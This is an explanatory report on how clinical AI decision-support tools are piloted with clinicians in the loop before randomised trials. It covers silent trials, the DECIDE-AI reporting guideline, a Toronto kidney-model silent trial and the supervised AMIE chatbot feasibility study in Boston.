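# Pilot studies of clinical AI tools with clinicians in the loop, before randomised trials

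## What is a clinical pilot of an AI tool, and why is it done before a randomised trial?

A clinical pilot of an AI tool is a small study in which clinicians use the tool with real patients before anyone commits to a large trial. The researchers want to know whether the tool is safe enough to go on with, whether doctors and nurses will actually use it, and what would go wrong with thousands of patients. They run the pilot after testing the software on stored records, which measures how often it gets the right answer. If the pilot goes well, the next step is a randomised trial, which measures whether patients do better because of the tool.

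An AI decision-support tool is software that uses AI to advise a clinician on diagnosis, tests or treatment, while the clinician decides. For example, a tool might mark a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray, or read a doctor's notes during a visit and warn that the drug just prescribed does not suit the diagnosis. Since 2016, US law has excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, as explained in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), gives the wording of the criteria, two of which come close to defining advice. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they are not meant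 to rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

"Human in the loop" means that a person reviews the AI's output before it affects care, or can interrupt or overrule it. In radiology, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, this mostly means that a radiologist reads and edits the software's output before it enters the patient's record. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes this from a "human on the loop", where the tool acts first and staff review selected actions afterwards. The distinction matters in a pilot because, when a clinician must rule on each piece of advice, every edit, override and rejection provides data about the tool. But the arrangement protects patients only to the extent that clinicians actually check the output. A tired doctor who accepts a suggestion without reading it is still formally in the loop. Researchers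 use the term "automation bias" for this habit of accepting a machine's advice without enough checking.

### Why a high score on stored data settles so little

Developers usually start by testing a tool on past cases whose answers they know. By 2022 some algorithms matched human experts on such tests, but there was little good evidence that they improved clinicians' performance or patients' health. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) call this gap by its existing name, the "AI chasm", and attribute it partly to neglect of early clinical studies.

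A tool can do well on stored data but change care much less often in the clinic. Suppose it catches 90% of missed diagnoses in a stored test set. In the clinic, the notes contain what the tool needs in 80% of those cases. The doctor looks at the advice 60% of the time, and acts on it 70% of the time after looking. If these chances are independent, the tool changes care in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 30%, of the missed diagnoses, and in some of those the change will come too late to help. The stored test measured only the first number, and did not show how often doctors would follow the tool when it was wrong.

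Each of those numbers can change. Patients in the clinic differ from those in the training data, and even small differences, known as dataset shift, can change a tool's performance and cause unexpected harm. Clinicians differ in experience, and their trust in a tool rises or falls as they watch it succeed and fail, so the same software may have a different effect in its twentieth week than in its first. The software around the AI also matters, since a warning shown after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy is a different intervention from one shown a minute earlier.

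*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, covers fifteen studies of predictive and decision-support AI. It found mixed results among the clinical decision-support systems, with a clear divide between tools built into the clinical workflow and tools that only sent passive alerts. One American study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia reported that the adjusted odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool. AI tools can therefore benefit patients in practice, but a test on stored cases could not have shown that result.

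### What a randomised trial can do that a smaller study cannot

A randomised trial assigns people to the tool or to usual care by chance. Without random assignment, the groups tend to differ before the tool has any effect. For example, keener doctors may volunteer to try it, or the clinic may switch it on in a quiet month. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those nobody thought to measure, so the remaining difference in outcomes can be credited to the tool.

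A randomised trial needs enough patients to detect a tool's effect reliably. Suppose 10% of patients under usual care return to hospital within a month, and the tool truly cuts this to 8%. With 100 patients in each group, the expected numbers of returns would be ten and eight, and about one time in four the group with the tool would have more returns by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, the trial would need roughly 3,200 patients in each group.

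A study of that size is slow and expensive, and it answers only one question about one version of a tool used in one way. If half the clinicians ignore the tool, or the developers rebuild it halfway through, thousands of patients will have taken part in a trial that is hard to interpret. Ethical principles also rule out exposing people to the risks of medical research unnecessarily. A pilot is done first to find avoidable failures when they waste less time and money and affect fewer patients.

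### "Pilot" and "feasibility" as trial methodologists use the words

Trial methodologists use "pilot" more narrowly than most people do, and they took some time to agree on its meaning. Two British bodies had defined it differently. The National Institute for Health Research treated feasibility studies as an earlier step and pilots as small versions of the main study. The Medical Research Council held that a pilot need not be a small version of the main study, as long as it addressed the main uncertainties.

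Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, first defined pilot and feasibility studies as separate kinds of study. Over 70% of the 93 people in their first survey round found the definitions appropriate, but the comments showed a lot of confusion, and at an open meeting 14 of 15 voters preferred definitions that let the two overlap. The team then examined 27 recent studies that prepared for a trial. Seventeen used both words in the title or abstract, and no design feature distinguished the studies called "pilot" from those called "feasibility".

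They therefore defined pilot studies as a type of feasibility study. Researchers do a feasibility study to find out whether something can be done, whether to proceed with it and, if so, how. In a pilot study, they address the same questions by running the future study, or part of it, on a smaller scale. A questionnaire asking surgeons and patients whether they would accept a trial of hip surgery is a feasibility study but not a pilot, because it tries out no part of the trial.

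The scheme sorts early studies of AI tools fairly cleanly. Interviewing nurses about whether they would use a sepsis warning is feasibility work. Running the warning for a month on one ward, with a trial planned, is a non-randomised pilot. Switching it on for a random half of the patients on that ward makes it a randomised pilot. If nobody has a trial in mind, the month on the ward is strictly not a pilot, though nearly everyone would call it one. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticises calling studies pilots merely because they were small or ran at a single centre. For AI tools, it is hard to avoid using "pilot" more loosely for any early, small, live test, since much of the early evidence comes from hospitals and companies that were simply trying something out. A pilot in this looser sense may not lead to a decision about a trial.

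The same group wrote the standard for reporting the randomised kind. Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, extended CONSORT, the checklist that medical journals use for randomised trials, to pilot and feasibility trials, and made no distinction between the two words there. The extension applies directly only to randomised studies, although its principles carry over to others. It puts feasibility first among a pilot's aims. A team may ask:

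- how many of the people it approaches are eligible, agree to join and stay to the end;
- whether staff deliver the intervention as planned, and whether they and the patients find it acceptable;
- whether the outcome measures can be collected, and how much data goes missing;
- how much the outcomes vary, which the team needs in order to work out the size of the main trial.

The extension advises against testing whether the intervention works, because a pilot is usually too small to tell. However, a pilot may assess potential effectiveness using an intermediate measure, such as blood oxygen instead of survival, if the study is large enough for the test. For an AI tool, the natural equivalent would be a process outcome, such as the number of errors in the notes. The design should also include a way to decide what happens next, often using progression criteria, which are thresholds fixed in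 advance.

One of the extension's examples shows how a pilot can expose a design flaw. Researchers planned to compare accelerated surgery for hip fracture with standard care, and required medical clearance before randomising patients. After eleven patients, they noticed that patients in the standard-care group were also getting early surgery, because they went onto the operating list once cleared. The team moved randomisation to the moment of diagnosis. In a full trial, the flaw would have obscured the difference the trial was meant to measure.

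### The stages, beside drugs and surgery

Vasey and colleagues place early live studies in a sequence of stages, which they compare with two older frameworks, the phases of drug trials and IDEAL. IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term study) is used to evaluate new surgical operations.

| Stage for an AI tool | What happens | Drugs | Surgery (IDEAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline validation on stored data | The software runs on past cases or simulations | Preclinical work | Stage 0 |
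| Silent evaluation | The software runs on current patients, but those treating them do not see its output | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Early live evaluation | Clinicians see the output and can act on it, at small scale | Phases 1 and 2 | Stages 1, 2a and 2b |
| Large comparative trial | Researchers compare care with and without the tool | Phase 3 | Stage 3 |
| Monitoring after release | Hospitals and makers watch for rare or late problems | Phase 4 | Stage 4 |

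According to the FDA's guide to clinical research, *Step 3*, phase 1 drug trials enrol 20 to 100 people to study side effects and how much of the drug the body can tolerate. Phase 2 trials enrol up to several hundred patients, which the agency says is still too few to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 trials enrol 300 to 3,000, and phase 4 trials follow several thousand after approval. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so only six or seven of every hundred that enter testing in people pass all three. The guide gives no comparable figures for AI tools, but the drug record is a reason not to treat an encouraging early study as a forecast.

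Surgery is the closer relative. A drug's formula is fixed before phase 1, whereas a new operation changes as surgeons learn it, and its results depend on who is holding the instruments. The same is true of an AI tool, with its updates, its prompts and its varied users. Hirst, Philippou and colleagues (2019), in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation*, give each IDEAL stage a question of its own. Stage 1 asks what the new idea is and why anyone needs it. Stage 2a asks whether the procedure has become stable enough for others to copy, and stage 2b whether the team has dealt with whatever might wreck a randomised trial. Stage 3 compares the procedure with current practice, and stage 4 looks for rare or late harms and for drift in how surgeons use it. (Hirst and colleagues prefer "pre-IDEAL" to "stage 0" for the laboratory work.)

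Their example of a good stage 2a report is a two-surgeon team's account of robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus. The surgeons reported every patient in order from the first, with blood loss, operating time and complications, and noted where in the series they changed their technique and why. A team piloting an AI tool can log new software versions and reworded warnings in the same way. Such changes would make the results of a phase 3 trial harder to interpret, but they are a large part of the purpose of a pilot, as long as the team makes them safely and reports them.

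### DECIDE-AI, the reporting standard for early live studies

Before 2022, researchers had reporting guidelines, finished or in preparation, for tests of AI on stored data and for large randomised trials, but none for the first use of an AI tool in live care. DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in May 2022, fills that gap. It covers small-scale studies in which AI supports human judgement rather than replacing it, and the decisions it supports affect patients.

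The group built the checklist through a Delphi process, in which experts rate a list of proposals, see how everyone else rated them, and rate again. The 151 experts came from 18 countries and 20 stakeholder groups, including clinicians, engineers, regulators, ethicists and patient representatives. They started with 54 candidate items and dropped only two after the first round, both on health economics, which many raters saw as a separate matter. Sixteen people then voted on each remaining item in online meetings in June 2021, and an item needed 80% of the votes to be kept. The final checklist has 27 items, of which 17 are specific to AI and divide into 28 sub-items, and 10 would suit almost any study. Europe, and especially the United Kingdom, was overrepresented on the panel, so the panel may have given too little weight to the problems of clinics elsewhere.

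The guideline aims to improve reporting on four matters: clinical utility at small scale, safety, human factors (how people and the tool affect each other's performance) and preparation for larger trials. The 17 AI-specific items ask a research team to report, in substance:

- what the tool is for, who should use it, and whether the results support that use (items 1, 2 and 15);
- which patients and which clinicians took part, how the team recruited them, and what training the clinicians had (items 3 and 9);
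- which version of the tool ran, on what data, what its users saw, and what changed along the way (items 4 and 11);
- where the tool entered the workflow, who made the final decision, and how often people used it as intended (items 5 and 10);
- when clinicians agreed with the tool, when they departed from it or changed their minds, and why (item 12);
- what errors and harms occurred, how often, from what apparent causes, and whether anyone could correct them (items 6, 13 and 16);
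- how usable the tool was, and how its users' performance changed with practice (items 7 and 14);
- any steps taken towards an ethical goal such as fairness, and whether others can obtain the data and code (items 8 and 17).

This list includes clinicians as study participants in their own right. The experts debated this at length and agreed on it because a user's experience can change how well the tool works. They left out the interpretability of the tool's output and users' trust in it, which many readers would expect to find, because nobody had an accepted way to measure either.

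DECIDE-AI sets out what a team should report but doesn't prescribe a study design. A study with no comparison group can comply, and so can a non-randomised trial. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, the entry for DECIDE-AI in a public library of reporting guidelines, warns that such guidelines are not tools for designing studies or judging their quality. For example, a team that never measured a learning curve can satisfy the item on learning curves by saying so and giving a reason. A weak study can therefore meet every item, though the reader will at least be able to see its weaknesses.

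Compliance with the DECIDE-AI guideline looks poor so far. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. The studies, published between 2020 and 2023, reported 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones, which set an AI pilot apart from any other small study. None cited DECIDE-AI. The low figure partly reflects which studies were included. About half came out before the guideline did, and the reviewers counted a study as early clinical evaluation if its patients had given informed consent, which let in work that mainly measured diagnostic accuracy and had little workflow to describe.

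Other guidance does not make up for this. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks against ten ethical principles from UNESCO. Human oversight was the least covered principle, with 24.4% of the frameworks addressing it.

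## What is tested before the tool can influence care?

A research team can test a tool on current patients before any clinician acts on its advice. The main method is the silent trial, in which the tool runs on live patient data while the team hides its output from the people treating those patients. Software developers tend to call this shadow mode. Some teams also use simulation, in which they give clinicians practice cases or build a computer model of the clinic that includes the tool.

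### Running the tool where nobody can see it

The team first freezes the tool, so that a single version runs throughout, and connects it to the hospital's live records. A stored dataset is complete, but a live record fills up over hours or days, and the tool may need a blood result that the laboratory hasn't sent yet. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes a worse problem, in which some models rely on tests that doctors order only once they suspect the disease. Such a model can perform well on past records but have little data when a warning would be most useful.

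The software then logs every prediction, with the time and the model version. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe a system that does this for pathology, the branch of medicine that examines tissue. They used it at three institutions to run EAGLE, a model that uses an ordinary slide of a lung tumour to predict whether the cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene. At set intervals, the software searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases and sends each slide to the model. The searches overlap in time to avoid missing cases, and the software gives each combination of slide and model version a fingerprint to avoid running it twice. Staff can later add new information to the stored prediction.

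Much can go wrong before the model's accuracy matters. The search may miss an eligible patient, the slide may be unavailable, the job may crash, or the result may arrive after the doctor needed it. A log lets the team count each kind of failure. Campanella and colleagues showed that their software runs at three sites, but they state that this does not establish that a model is effective or safe.

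Hiding the output from clinicians protects patients from bad advice and keeps the tool from distorting the measurement of its own accuracy. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a nurse who sees the warning starts treatment in time to prevent it. The record then shows a false alarm. One of the studies reviewed in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found that this feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse. A silent trial is therefore the last good chance to measure accuracy on current patients before the tool starts changing the outcomes it predicts.

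The team then waits for the true outcome, which can take minutes or years and for some patients is never known. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about twenty times as much, and only some patients get one. A silent trial on everyone with an electrocardiogram would therefore lack the true outcome for most of them. Scanning a random sample of the patients who would not otherwise get an echocardiogram would supply some of the missing outcomes, but the study would then affect care.

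Language models pose a different problem, because no later event shows whether a paragraph of advice was right. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk uses of these models, which means recording the outputs without acting on them at first. Someone still has to judge a sample of those outputs, and clinicians' time probably limits the sample size more than computing does.

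### What the comparison can reveal

By comparing predictions with outcomes, the team can check accuracy, but the number of alerts the tool would have sent is often more useful. If 8 of a hospital's 400 inpatients will deteriorate on a given day, a model that catches 90% of those 8 and correctly sends no alert for 90% of the other 392 would send about 46 alerts, of which 39 would be false. The same model would have looked far better on a stored test set with equal numbers of sick and well patients, where 90% of its alerts would have been correct.

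The team can test other thresholds on the logged scores without disturbing anyone. If a higher threshold caught only 60% of the deteriorating patients but raised no alert for 97% of the rest, there would be about 17 alerts a day, 5 of them true. Whether to accept about two more missed patients a day in return for 27 fewer false alarms is a clinical decision, and the staff who will answer the alerts should have a say. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list choosing risk thresholds among the main uses of a silent trial, along with checking data security, workflow and local fairness.

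Timing also matters, because an accurate alert is no help if it arrives an hour after the doctor has recognised the problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* proposes that teams report how often the model's first alert came before staff recognised the change in the patient's condition, and by how long. This comparison is valid only if the alert did not influence when staff noticed the change.

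A silent trial can also show that the patients have changed since the training data were collected, or that the tool performs worse for some groups. Differences between groups are hard to establish because each group needs enough true cases of its own. The published silent trial of a kidney model shows both the method's value and this weakness.

### The model that flagged every kidney

Hydronephrosis is swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. In many infants it goes away without treatment, while others need surgery to clear an obstruction. To find out which infants need surgery, doctors usually repeat an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation. A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model to predict from early ultrasound images which kidneys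 would need an operation.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe running the tool on new patients between August and December 2020. A research group recorded the predictions while the clinical team, who could not see them, treated the infants as usual. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case than to a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

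The model had an AUC of 0.90 on stored data but only 0.50 in the silent trial. It flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although 387 were not. In a live clinic, these false alarms could have led to needless worry and testing for many families.

The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61 weeks in the training data. The share of obstructed kidneys that were on the right side had risen from 36% to 42%. The image files had also changed from JPEGs in the training data to PNGs, some of them unprocessed. The team tested each explanation in turn. In the table, sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it did not flag.

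| Tested on | Change to the model or data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data (a random fifth) | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Silent trial 1 | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Silent trial 1 | Age and side added as inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Silent trial 1 | Age set to zero | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Silent trial 1 | Side set to zero | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Silent trial 1 | Images saved as JPEGs | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
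| Silent trial 1 | Images saved as JPEGs, age and side added | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Silent trial 2 | Retrained with silent trial 1 data; JPEGs | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
| Silent trial 2 | Retrained with silent trial 1 data; JPEGs, age and side added | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

Kwong and colleagues list all three causes in their summary, but their results suggest that the file format caused nearly all of the failure. Adjusting for age and side barely changed the AUC, while saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised it to 0.84. Repeating the original preparation steps had not been enough, because the files also had to be saved and reopened in the old format.

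The 0.85 is a weaker result than it appears, since the team arrived at the repair by trying things on the same patients until the score improved. The second silent trial, with 711 kidney images from 202 new patients, is the proper test, and there the model held up at 0.91 to 0.92. (The 711 include repeat scans of the same child, which the team counted as if they were independent, so the evidence is somewhat thinner than the number suggests.)

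An AUC of 0.91 does not establish how a doctor could use the tool. Of the 711 kidneys, 75 were obstructed. At the chosen threshold, the model would have flagged about 73 of those and about 293 unobstructed ones, so about one flag in five would have been right. Only 2 of the roughly 345 unflagged kidneys were obstructed. The model therefore looks more useful for sparing some children further tests than for choosing whom to operate on, though the team would need a live study to find out whether doctors and parents would accept an unflagged result as reassurance.

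The check for bias is the weakest part of the study. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that included obstructed kidneys, and Kwong and colleagues conclude that this supports the model's safety. But the 100% for children with swelling on both sides is based on one obstructed kidney, and the 100% for girls is based on six, so the true sensitivity for girls could be as low as about 54%. They also write that specificity was above 50% in every group, but it was 48% for swelling on the left in their own figures.

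Joshi and colleagues think that reviewing the differences between the two sets of patients before the silent trial would have saved time and resources. That seems right as general advice, but here a comparison of ages and diagnoses would have led the team to the wrong causes, and someone would still have had to think of checking the file extension. Running the whole system on live data is useful because it exposes faults nobody thought to look for.

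The team also looked at ease of use and families' views. A user without training could get a prediction in under a minute. Of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 34 said they most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, which is what the model predicts. About two thirds supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor. The team used these answers to decide what to explain to families.

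### How often teams do this, and how well

El Arab and colleagues describe a silent trial in which a model ran in real time, with its outputs withheld from clinicians, and its performance stayed stable while conditions in the hospital changed. But Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist who worked on the kidney study, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard", based on what she saw at the Toronto hospital. If models are often dropped at this stage elsewhere too, published silent trials probably give too favourable a picture, because teams have little reason to write about those models.

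*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Health*) gives the best count of published silent trials. Tikhomirov and colleagues searched three databases for studies from 2015 to 2025, found 891 articles, and judged that 75 described a silent trial. Researchers ran the trials for different reasons and reported different things. They also used different names for them, including "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation", which makes the studies hard to find.

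Most of the 75 studies reported the AUC or similar technical scores. Far fewer checked the tool's outputs against what was actually wrong with local patients, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. This is a serious gap because calculating an AUC requires a reference answer, and many teams presumably took theirs from existing records, errors included. The studies also reported less on how people would work with the tool, or what staff and patients thought of it. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov adds that some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful.

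Hospitals that buy a tool often do less than this. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, 61% check accuracy on their own patients and 44% check for bias. Well-resourced health systems check more often than rural ones. The article also cites a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, that had an AUC of 0.63 when outsiders tested it, far below the advertised figure.

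Silent trials have no formal guideline. The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), led by McCradden, is trying to write one. The group prefers the term "translational trial", partly because "silent" sounds secretive and partly because it wants the trials to cover more than technical performance. The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* lists what the group would add, including human factors, legal and ethical questions, cost, environmental effects and the public's acceptance of the tool. The group plans to reach agreement through surveys and interviews with experts, then produce practical guides for different kinds of hospitals.

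CANAIRI has not yet published its finished guidance. According to a sponsored article from 2026, Adelaide University's *Bridging Healthcare Gaps with AI*, drafting may begin in early 2027 and the final version should follow in the middle of that year, with drafts released along the way. Until then, a hospital has to design its own silent trial. A small hospital that struggles to check accuracy may not manage the longer list, which adds an environmental review, so CANAIRI will have to say which parts are essential.

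### Advice that nobody sees

Even a wider silent trial cannot show how clinicians respond to the tool, because they never see its advice. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, a silent trial could measure how many the tool catches and how often the notes contain the information it needs, but not how often doctors look at the advice or act on it.

A silent trial, in which the tool runs but doctors don't see its output, can set an upper limit on the tool's benefit. If the tool flags 100 real problems and doctors had already dealt with 85 of them, it could have helped with at most 15. Counting the cases in which the doctor was right and the tool was wrong also gives a rough limit on the harm if doctors deferred to the tool. The true effect would fall between those limits, depending on when doctors followed the tool and when they relied on their own judgment.

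For this reason Joshi and colleagues treat a tool's advice as an intervention, like a drug, that has a causal effect on patients. They suggest off-policy evaluation as one way to estimate that effect from existing records. In the simplest version, researchers find past patients whose doctors happened to do what the tool would have advised, and adjust for how those patients differed from the rest. The method relies on assumptions that may fail in practice, above all that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

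Shadow mode is also useful after a tool goes live. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, ran its tool in the background for clinicians in the comparison group, without showing them the output, to learn which alerts they would have received.

### Simulation with clinicians, and with computers

A team can see how clinicians respond to a tool without risking patients by giving them cases that don't affect anyone's care. The simplest way is to ask them to rate the tool's output. In a Brazilian study, *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, health professionals used a simulation environment to judge instructions that language models had written for patients. The researchers sent 1,111 invitations. Of the 134 people who consented and received training, 72 never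 completed an evaluation. The dropout may have more to do with unpaid work on a computer than with the tool, but it matters to a team planning a live study, because the professionals who stay are probably more enthusiastic than those who will have to use the tool later.

A more demanding test has clinicians make decisions with and without the tool. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a language model helped readers of brain MRI scans. The readers were faster and, on average, more accurate, but the model also led them to change some decisions wrongly. A silent trial would have recorded the model's mistakes without showing that readers would adopt them.

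Practice cases are limited because participants know they are being watched, have no queue of patients waiting, and don't use the clinic's computers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that at Penda, testing before deployment did not reveal that slow systems would delay the tool's feedback to many clinicians.

The other kind of simulation is a computer program, with no human participants, that imitates how patients move through a clinic. It includes arrival rates, waiting times, numbers of staff and beds, and the chance that a clinician follows the tool's advice. Researchers run it with and without the tool and compare the results, which can reveal bottlenecks that accuracy scores don't measure. If each of the 46 daily alerts in the earlier example takes a nurse ten minutes to review, the reviews take nearly eight hours of nursing time a day. Similarly, a model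 that correctly identifies patients for intensive care will not save lives if the beds are full.

*In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) found at least 886 studies of decision-support systems over three decades, fewer than 3% of which simulated the care pathway to estimate the tool's effects. That share may have grown since the search in May 2023, because most of the simulation studies it found came out after 2019. The simulation studies mostly looked at patients, processes and costs, and neglected staff well-being.

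The weak point of these programs is the figure for how often clinicians follow the advice. In the hospital with 46 alerts, the model correctly flags about 7 deteriorating patients a day. If nurses and doctors act on 70% of those alerts, about 5 patients get earlier attention, and if they act on 20%, one or two do. The researcher can run the program with both figures, but has to watch clinicians use the tool with real patients to find out which is closer.

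## What does a live pilot look like from start to finish?

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, chatted with an AI about their symptoms before they saw a clinician. The AI was AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot. The pilot was a single-arm study, meaning every participant used the chatbot and there was no comparison group.

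AMIE differs from a typical decision-support tool because the patient uses it. The clinician still decides on the diagnosis and treatment, but the patient sees the AI's list of possibilities first. The hospital therefore added a physician to watch each chat live.

### The chatbot and the clinic

Google had already tested AMIE on actors trained to play patients, and its diagnoses were at least as good as those of primary care doctors. Real patients are harder to interview because they may be anxious, type slowly or struggle to describe what is wrong.

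The Boston version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model that Google had not retrained for medicine. The team guided it with written instructions, which they revised after feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with AI-simulated patients. Each chat had five phases: an introduction, questions about the complaint, further questions to test the likely diagnoses, an assessment, and time for the patient's own questions. Throughout the chat, the software updated a case summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan, and used them to choose the next question.

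The study took place at Healthcare Associates, a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients, 56 senior ("attending") physicians, 110 doctors in training ("residents") and 15 nurse practitioners. An "urgent care" visit there is a prompt appointment for a new problem, and triage staff had already ruled out emergencies. Participants had to be adult patients of the practice, have one main complaint, speak mainly English, use the online patient portal and own a computer. The study excluded pregnant patients because of limits set by the hospital's ethics committee. It also excluded people with mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on such complaints.

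### One patient's path

Suppose a woman books an appointment for a knee that started hurting last week. A research coordinator, who checks new bookings every day, sees that she qualifies, sends her an information sheet through the portal and then phones her. The sheet explains the risks and says that her decision will not affect her care. She signs a consent form online.

Up to five days before her appointment, she fills in a questionnaire about herself, her experience with chatbots and her attitude to AI. She then joins a video call on her laptop and shares her screen with a supervising physician, who turns off their own camera and microphone once the chat begins. AMIE asks about the knee, summarises her answers and invites corrections. It then lists possible diagnoses, worded as topics to raise at the appointment, and suggests next steps if she asks for them.

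After the chat, the supervisor speaks to the patient on the same call, answers her concerns and corrects anything the AI got wrong. The patient then rates the conversation and answers the questions about AI again. Research staff email the transcript and an automatic summary to the clinician she is due to see, who is never the physician who watched the chat. AMIE also writes a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers store for later comparison without showing it to her or her clinician.

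The appointment goes ahead as usual. Afterwards, the clinician reports whether they read the transcript, whether it helped and whether it might have done harm, and she completes a final questionnaire.

Eight weeks later, three internists (specialists in adult medicine) read her medical record without seeing AMIE's output. They use test results, scans and specialists' notes from those weeks to settle on a final diagnosis. The team then compares AMIE's list with that diagnosis.

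### The safeguards

Seven board-certified internists took turns as supervisors. The team trained them to interrupt a chat if any of four things happened:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- the patient showed significant emotional distress because of the AI;
- the supervisor saw potential for clinical harm in the conversation;
- the patient asked to stop.

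The criterion on clinical harm leaves a lot to the supervisor's judgement. Brodeur and colleagues wrote the criteria that way to cover problems they could not foresee. A supervisor who noticed a mistake could also leave the chat running and correct it in the debrief a few minutes later, so the number of stops includes only the problems that a physician thought could not wait.

Five attending physicians saw the first ten patients at their appointments. The team then paused enrolment, as planned, until hospital staff had read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. The team resumed without changing the protocol. Such a pause adds little burden and limits how many patients are exposed to a fault that shows up early, though ten chats are too few to reveal a rare one.

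This protection requires a physician's full attention for each chat. Other forms of supervision, such as having a clinician review the messages afterwards, take less time but may catch an error later.

### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

The team planned to stop recruiting at 200 consents or 100 completed chats, whichever came first. They chose these numbers to suit the clinic's patient volume and to match earlier studies with actors.

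| Stage | Number | Lost before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled | 1,452 | Patients who were ineligible or did not agree to join |
| Agreed by phone | 140 | 20 did not complete the consent form and 6 missed the chat |
| Began the AI session | 114 | 7 had technical problems or departed from the protocol, 5 met system failures and 2 turned out to be ineligible |
| Completed the chat | 100 | 2 did not attend the appointment |
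| Included in the analysis | 98 | |

Brodeur and colleagues report a completion rate of 87.7%, or 100 of the 114 people who began. For someone planning a trial, 100 of 140, or 71%, is more useful because it also counts the people who agreed by phone but dropped out before beginning. The paper's figure of about 10% of urgent visits enrolled is based on the 140 who agreed, and the 100 who finished make up 7%. Neither percentage measures patients' willingness to take part, since the 1,452 urgent visits included people who couldn't have joined.

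The two ineligible patients had passed every check at booking. During the chat, one turned out to have a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem, neither of which matched the reason in their record. A clinic using the tool routinely would also see such patients, so it could not rely on the booking system to screen them out.

One of the two patients who missed their appointments had recovered. The other was outside Massachusetts that day, and state law did not allow the clinic to see her by video. Both saw their doctors later and came to no harm.

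### What the supervisors and clinicians noticed

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

According to Brodeur and colleagues, supervisors made clinical remarks to patients on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and one explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. The paper appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, and news accounts of that version give a higher count. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination (a statement the AI made up) and five chats to which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that up to six chats were corrected or added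 to. The higher count probably includes smaller additions. A physician found something worth adding or correcting in 3% to 6% of the chats, which is better evidence of how AMIE would do alone than the fact that no chat was stopped.

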